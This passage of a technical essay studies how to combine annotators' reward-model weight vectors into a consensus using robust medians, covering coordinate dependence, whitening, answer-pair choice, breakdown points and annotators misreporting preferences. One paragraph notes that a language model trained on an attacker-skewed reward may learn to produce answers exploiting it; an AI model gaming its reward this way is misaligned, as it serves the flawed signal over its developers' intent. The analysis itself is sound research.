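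Sparse autoencoders can be used to find special directions after a network is trained. They describe each output vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions match concepts that people recognise. A rotation usually destroys this sparsity, so the method picks out particular directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition* uses a dictionary of 16,384 directions for a network with 4,096 outputs. An annotator with vector θ gives a dictionary direction u the weight θ·u, and a developer could take the median of the annotators' weights for each direction. An invertible change of the network's outputs would leave these weights the same if the dictionary changed with it. But a new autoencoder trained on the changed outputs might find a different dictionary, because its training measures errors in the network's own coordinates.

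Directions for named concepts are not fully reproducible either. The same researchers had two language models write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as fluency or formatting, and took the average difference in the network's outputs as the direction for that quality. For six qualities, the cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed, although both sets of text looked correct. Different concepts can also have almost the same direction, as in one set of eleven concepts where the cosine between "safety" and "values" was 0.98. It would be very hard to separate an annotator's weight on one from their weight on the other.

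### Comparing training runs

*Reward Basis Decomposition* tests how repeatable a shared reward is by fitting the model to 941 users of the Community Alignment dataset from ten random starting points. The researchers converted the shared direction from each run back to the frozen network's coordinates and compared them. The average cosine between runs was 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000, so most of the early variation came from stopping too soon.

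Fitting the model separately to two halves of the users gave two vectors with a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies differed by 0.002. Two very different vectors can give similar rewards because the pairs in the data hardly vary in many of the 4,096 directions. Tests of reproducibility should therefore compare the rewards rather than the vectors.

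This experiment provides little evidence about medians. The encoder was frozen, and the shared direction came from fitting all users together instead of combining separate vectors. The fitted users also hardly differed. Removing the individual part of each user's weights changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. If annotators' vectors are nearly the same, the mean and both medians nearly coincide in any reasonable coordinates. The choice of rule matters more when annotators strongly disagree, as the invented annotators of Barreto and colleagues do.

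Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each setting, and Barreto and colleagues repeated their main experiments five times, but both use the runs to report how well the models predict or satisfy individual preferences. To measure how the coordinates affect the consensus, a developer would retrain the features with several seeds, fit the same annotators' vectors each time and compare each median's rewards on a fixed set of answers. The comparison should include the mean as a control. Because the mean is affine equivariant, any variation in its rewards reflects differences in what the runs learned about the annotators, and any additional variation in a median's rewards suggests an effect of the coordinates.

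## Medians that no linear change of features can move

When training leaves the units and angles of the features undetermined, the ordinary distance between two annotators' weight vectors is partly arbitrary. An invertible linear change of features leaves every verdict the same, so a geometric median that measures distance between annotators' verdicts gives the same consensus reward in all coordinates. The result still depends on which answer pairs the developer uses to compare annotators. Statisticians have also found medians with this property that need only the annotators' weight vectors, but these lose their protection against outliers when there are more features than annotators.

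Welk (2019), in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis*, objects that the geometric median relies on straight-line distances even when the data have no natural measure of distance. Weights on length and politeness have no common unit, but verdicts do, since a verdict of 1 always means the same odds in favour of the answer.

### Measuring distance by verdicts

Suppose two annotators have the vectors θ and θ′, and let u = θ − θ′. On a pair of answers with feature difference x, their verdicts differ by u·x. Over a chosen distribution of answer pairs, the root-mean-square gap between their verdicts is

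√E[(u·x)²] = √(uᵀCu), where C = E[xxᵀ].

C is the second-moment matrix of the feature differences. Its diagonal entries show how much answers typically differ in each feature, and its other entries show which features tend to differ together.

If a developer replaces φ with Aφ, then x becomes Ax, C becomes ACAᵀ and u becomes A⁻ᵀu. The new squared distance is

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀu) = uᵀA⁻¹ACAᵀA⁻ᵀu = uᵀCu,

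the same as before. The consensus vector z that minimises the sum of these distances to the annotators therefore becomes A⁻ᵀz, and all its verdicts stay the same.

In the three-annotator example, suppose half the pairs have the feature difference (1, 1) and half have (1, −1). C is then the identity matrix, so the distance between verdicts equals the ordinary distance between weights in the original features. The first two annotators' weights differ by (4, 0), a distance of 4. Dividing the first feature by ten multiplies its weight by ten, so the difference becomes (40, 0). The first entry of C becomes 0.01, so the distance is still √(0.01 × 1,600) = 4.

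| Description | Rows of C | Consensus in that description | Verdict on (1, 1) | Verdict using ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−0.155, −0.155) | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| First weight ten times larger | (0.01, 0), (0, 1) | (−1.547, −0.155) | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| φ₂ replaced with φ₂ − φ₁ | (1, −1), (−1, 2) | (−0.309, −0.155) | −0.31 | +1.15 |

In practice, a developer can whiten the features, which means replacing φ with C^(−1/2)φ, and then take the ordinary geometric median. Whitening makes the second-moment matrix equal to the identity. If two training runs have features that differ by a matrix A, and C′ = ACAᵀ is the second run's matrix, their whitened features differ by

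R = C′^(−1/2) A C^(1/2).

Since RRᵀ = C′^(−1/2)(ACAᵀ)C′^(−1/2) = I, R is a rotation. After whitening, the features from the two runs therefore differ only by a rotation. The geometric median rotates with the annotators' vectors, but the coordinate-wise median does not. Whitening before fitting these vectors also helps, because an L2 penalty then gives the same rewards in both runs.

A developer can do the calculation without a feature map by listing each annotator's verdicts on a fixed set of pairs and taking the geometric median of the lists. This median lies in the convex hull of the lists, so it is a weighted average of them. Applying the same weights to the annotators' reward functions gives a consensus reward for any answer. This works even if every annotator has a separate reward model with its own features.

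### The choice of answer pairs

The consensus now depends on the distribution of pairs, and the effect can be large. In the three-annotator example, three mixes give very different results:

| Equal numbers of pairs with these differences | Consensus vector | Verdict on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (−0.155, −0.155) | −0.31 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (0.333, 0.333) | +0.67 |

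The second and third annotators both favour (1, 1), but they disagree strongly about (1, −1). With the mix in the top row, their vectors are 5.66 apart, and each is 3.27 from the first annotator's. The angle at the first annotator's vector is exactly 120°, so the geometric median is that vector. With the mix in the bottom row, all three vectors are 3.27 apart. They form an equilateral triangle, and the geometric median is its centre, which is also the mean.

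As with voting, whoever selects the pairs influences the result, but people can argue about the selection. Someone who thinks medical questions deserve more weight can argue for adding more of them, but nobody has grounds to prefer one unit over another for the 17th output of a network. The developer can also publish the pairs and reuse them after retraining.

Another possible distance between verdicts is the average absolute gap, E|u·x|, which doesn't depend on the coordinates either. Minimising its sum over the annotators pulls the verdict on each pair towards the annotators' median verdict. If each pair changes only one feature, the result is the coordinate-wise median in those features. The method is therefore a version of the coordinate-wise median in which answer pairs replace the axes, and like the original, it can reverse a unanimous preference.

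### Directions that the pairs barely cover

If answers hardly ever differ in some feature, even a large disagreement about its weight adds little to the distance. For example, if the feature's mean square is 0.0001 and it varies independently of the others, two annotators whose weights on it differ by 10 are only 0.1 apart.

This is useful because fitted weights on such features are mostly noise. When verdicts are small and an annotator's m comparisons come from the same distribution as C, the fitted vector's errors have covariance of about 4C⁻¹/m. The expected squared error is 4/m times the trace of C⁻¹ in ordinary distance, but 4d/m in the distance between verdicts. With 100 comparisons and two independent features whose mean squares are 1 and 0.01, the two errors are 4.04 and 0.08. In ordinary distance, annotators who agree could look far apart because the second feature varied too little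 in their comparisons for its weight to be estimated well.

However, the consensus is then robust only on answers like those in the chosen pairs. Suppose the second feature's mean square is one millionth. Eight honest annotators have first weights of −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and second weights of zero, and an attacker reports (0, 1000). When distance is measured by verdicts, the attacker is only 1 away from (0, 0), no farther than the honest annotators, and the consensus is about (0, 244). Ordinary distance would give about (0, 0.24). The attack changes the verdict on a typical chosen pair by only 0.24, but an answer with one more unit of the second feature gains 244 in reward.

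A language model trained on this reward may learn to produce such answers, even if the original data contained none. The developer can reduce the risk by adding answers from partly trained models to the pairs and recomputing C.

C is singular if there is a direction in which no pair in the distribution varies, which always happens when there are fewer pairs than features. Two annotators with different vectors can then be at distance zero from each other. Unless the annotators' lists of verdicts all lie on one line, the median still determines the verdicts on the chosen pairs, but many consensus vectors give those verdicts. Weiszfeld's method, starting from the mean, picks one of these vectors, a choice that doesn't depend on the coordinates. However, that vector's verdicts on other pairs depend on annotators' weights that the data may not have determined.

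Adding a small multiple of the identity to C makes it invertible, but also makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Adding more pairs is better, and it is easy because nobody needs to label them.

### Medians that use only the annotator vectors

Statisticians usually have no equivalent of answer pairs, so they have looked for affine equivariant medians that use only the data points. Two of these replace distance with something that linear changes of the features preserve.

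The halfspace median, or Tukey median, is the point with the greatest depth. The depth of a vector z is the smallest number of annotator vectors in any halfspace that contains z. For reward models, each halfspace corresponds to a feature difference x and contains the annotators whose verdicts on x are at least as high as z's. If a consensus vector has depth 20, then on every possible pair at least 20 annotators have verdicts at least as high as its own, and at least 20 have verdicts at least as low. With n annotators and d features, the median always has a depth of at least n/(d + 1).

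With two features, the Oja median is the point z that minimises the total area of the triangles formed by z and each pair of annotator vectors. With d features, it minimises the total volume of simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, each formed by z and d annotator vectors. A linear change of features multiplies all the volumes by the same number, so the minimiser undergoes the same change as the annotator vectors. *Affine-equivariant inference for multivariate location under Lp loss functions* (2022) describes a family of estimators that connects this median with the geometric median, which minimises the total length of the line segments from z to the annotator vectors.

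Other methods standardise the annotator vectors, take a median and then reverse the standardisation. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* explains how Chakraborty and Chaudhuri did this for the coordinate-wise median. They choose d + 1 of the data points, take one as the origin, and use the differences between it and the other d as axes. In the three-annotator example, this always returns the vector of the annotator chosen as the origin, so the verdict on (1, 1) is −2 or +2 depending on which annotator is chosen.

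The version Welk describes transforms the points so that their covariance matrix is the identity, then takes the geometric median. But the covariance matrix is sensitive to outliers. Suppose four annotators have the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fifth reports (1000, 0). The ordinary geometric median is about (0.62, 0), while the standardised one is about (115, 0). A single bad vector can move the standardised median arbitrarily far.

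Hettmansperger and Randles (2002), in *A practical affine equivariant multivariate median*, avoid this by using only directions to measure spread. Their method finds a centre z and a matrix V together. Yan, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *High-Dimensional Hettmansperger-Randles Estimator and its Applications*, give the steps:

1. Subtract the current centre from every vector and multiply the results by V^(−1/2).
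2. Move the centre by one round of Weiszfeld's method in these coordinates.
3. Recompute V from the directions of the standardised vectors, ignoring their lengths.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

At the end, the unit pulls in the standardised coordinates cancel and are spread evenly over all directions. A distant vector has no more effect on V than a near one in the same direction, but V may not exist if too many vectors lie in one direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) gives a condition for V to exist when the centre is fixed: any k-dimensional subspace through the centre must contain less than a share k/d of the vectors. This condition fails if more than 1/d of the annotators' vectors lie on one line through the centre.

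| Median | Equivariant under | Breakdown point | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | Shifts and stretches | ½ | About nd operations |
| Geometric | Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling | ½ | About nd per round |
| Geometric, distance between verdicts | Shifts and all invertible linear changes, if C changes too | ½ if C is invertible | About nd per round after whitening |
| Halfspace | Shifts and all invertible linear changes | At least 1/(d + 1), and up to ⅓ | About n² log n for two features, impractical for many |
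| Oja | Shifts and all invertible linear changes | Approaches 0 as n grows | About n^d to evaluate one point |
| Geometric, standardised by covariance | Shifts and all invertible linear changes | 1/n | About nd² once, then nd per round |
| Hettmansperger–Randles | Shifts and all invertible linear changes | Above 0, at most about 1/d | About nd² + d³ per round |

Donoho and Gasko (1992) gave the halfspace median's breakdown points in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, and found that the higher one is possible for symmetric data. For the Oja median with two features, Fischer and colleagues give a breakdown point of 2/(n + 2), so two bad vectors are enough to move it arbitrarily far, however many honest ones there are. The Oja median is also impractical to compute, because with 100 annotators and ten features, each candidate consensus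 requires adding up the volumes of about 17 trillion simplices.

When annotators greatly outnumber features, an affine equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point close to ½. One such estimator is the minimum covariance determinant, which averages the half of the vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

### Fewer annotators than features

None of these methods helps when a few hundred annotators have vectors with 4,096 entries. Suppose a rule uses only the annotator vectors, treats all annotators alike and is equivariant under every invertible linear change. If the n vectors are linearly independent, which is typical when n is at most d, the rule can only return a fixed multiple of their mean:

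1. Some invertible linear change B swaps θ₁ and θ₂ and leaves the other annotator vectors where they are. If n is less than d, B can also double everything in the remaining directions.
2. B only reorders the annotators, so the rule's output z stays the same. By equivariance the output also becomes Bz, so Bz = z.
3. Because B doubles the remaining directions, z can have no part in them. It therefore has the form a₁θ₁ + … + aₙθₙ, and the swap requires a₁ = a₂. The same argument applies to every other pair of annotators, so all the coefficients are equal.
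4. A linear change can turn any set of n linearly independent vectors into any other, so the common coefficient never changes. If the rule always stays in the convex hull, the coefficient is 1/n and the rule is the mean.

So with few annotators, a rule that is fully independent of the coordinates gives none of the protection that a median was supposed to give. One hostile annotator can move the consensus anywhere, unless the rule ignores all the annotators and always returns zero.

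If the rule is also equivariant under shifts, the same reasoning applies when there is one more annotator than there are features, as in the three-annotator example. Welk notes that for three points in a plane, the covariance-standardised median is always their mean, and every point in the triangle they form is an Oja median. Every point in the triangle is also a halfspace median. Taking the centre of the triangle, as Fischer and colleagues do when a median isn't unique, gives the mean again.

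This result does not apply to the geometric median with distances between verdicts, because that rule also uses C. The change B in the proof would reorder the annotators but alter C, so the rule need not return the same vector. The result does not apply to votes either, since they need answers to vote on. A developer with more features than annotators who wants both robustness and independence from the coordinates therefore has to use information about the answers.

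Yan and colleagues adapt the Hettmansperger–Randles method to data with more features than points, but their version depends on the coordinates. It starts from a sparse estimate of the inverse of V. When it updates V, it discards every entry that links two features more than three places apart in the list. This may make sense if neighbouring features are related, but the order of a network's outputs is usually arbitrary, and a rotation would change which entries the method discards.

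The original method is practical when there are many annotators and few features, as in the Community Alignment experiment. But with that experiment's 15 features, its breakdown point would be at most about 1/15, or 7%.

### Standardising by the answers or by the annotators

Standardising by C or by the spread of the annotator vectors removes the effect of units and angles. C depends on the answer pairs and not on the labels, so annotators can't change the distance between two given reward functions by lying. They can change it if they also write the prompts, as users of Chatbot Arena do. An annotator can always change the spread, however, because it includes their own vector. In the example with five annotators, one false report changed the scale of the first feature for everybody.

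Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under either method. The median based on verdicts allows this because it is a skewed geometric median with C^(1/2) as its matrix. Standardising by the annotators' covariance is worse when there are three annotators and two features, because the rule is then the mean and any one annotator can misreport to get exactly the vector they want.

Standardising by the annotators' spread shrinks the directions in which they disagree most, which can help. In the earlier example, ten of the eleven annotators disagreed strongly about the first feature but agreed that the second was good. The ordinary geometric median gave the second feature a negative weight, as the eleventh annotator did. Standardising by covariance gives a median of about (0, 0.94), where the second feature's weight is positive.

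With C, the result depends on how the answers vary. If the two features vary independently, the consensus weight on the second becomes positive only when answers typically differ less than half as much in the first feature as in the second. A dispute therefore has little influence on the result unless it affects many answers.

Standardising by the spread shrinks the directions in which annotators disagree, but it also magnifies those in which they nearly agree. Suppose one annotator's weight on accuracy is 5.5 and everyone else's is between 4.9 and 5.1, while weights on length range from −3 to 3. After standardising, that annotator may look like an extreme outlier and lose influence over the combined weight on length, even though the difference in accuracy might be a fitting error. With C, a difference of 0.4 in the weight on accuracy matters little unless answers differ greatly in accuracy.

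*GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also uses standardising, to combine an answer's rewards for several criteria, such as correctness and conciseness, when training language models. An earlier method, GDPO, normalises each score separately, which removes differences in scale but ignores correlations. Gupta and colleagues argue that this counts redundant criteria twice and lets high-variance trade-offs dominate when criteria conflict. GEOMA instead standardises the whole vector of scores by its covariance matrix, then combines the results using either Nash welfare, which is based on the product of utilities, or SoftMin, a smooth version of the minimum.

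On mathematical reasoning, GEOMA raised accuracy by 1.5% on average over GDPO and used tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, 1.5 times as efficiently. It also did better at using software tools. These gains are for the whole method, which changes both how scores are standardised and how they are combined, and the scores come from different criteria rather than from disagreeing annotators.

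Standardising by C is the closer parallel, because GEOMA's covariance matrix describes scores given to answers. But standardised scores still have an identity covariance matrix after any rotation, and rotating them can change both Nash welfare and SoftMin. This need not matter for named criteria, because their original axes can fix the orientation. For a network's outputs, the developer would need a rotation-equivariant rule, such as the geometric median.
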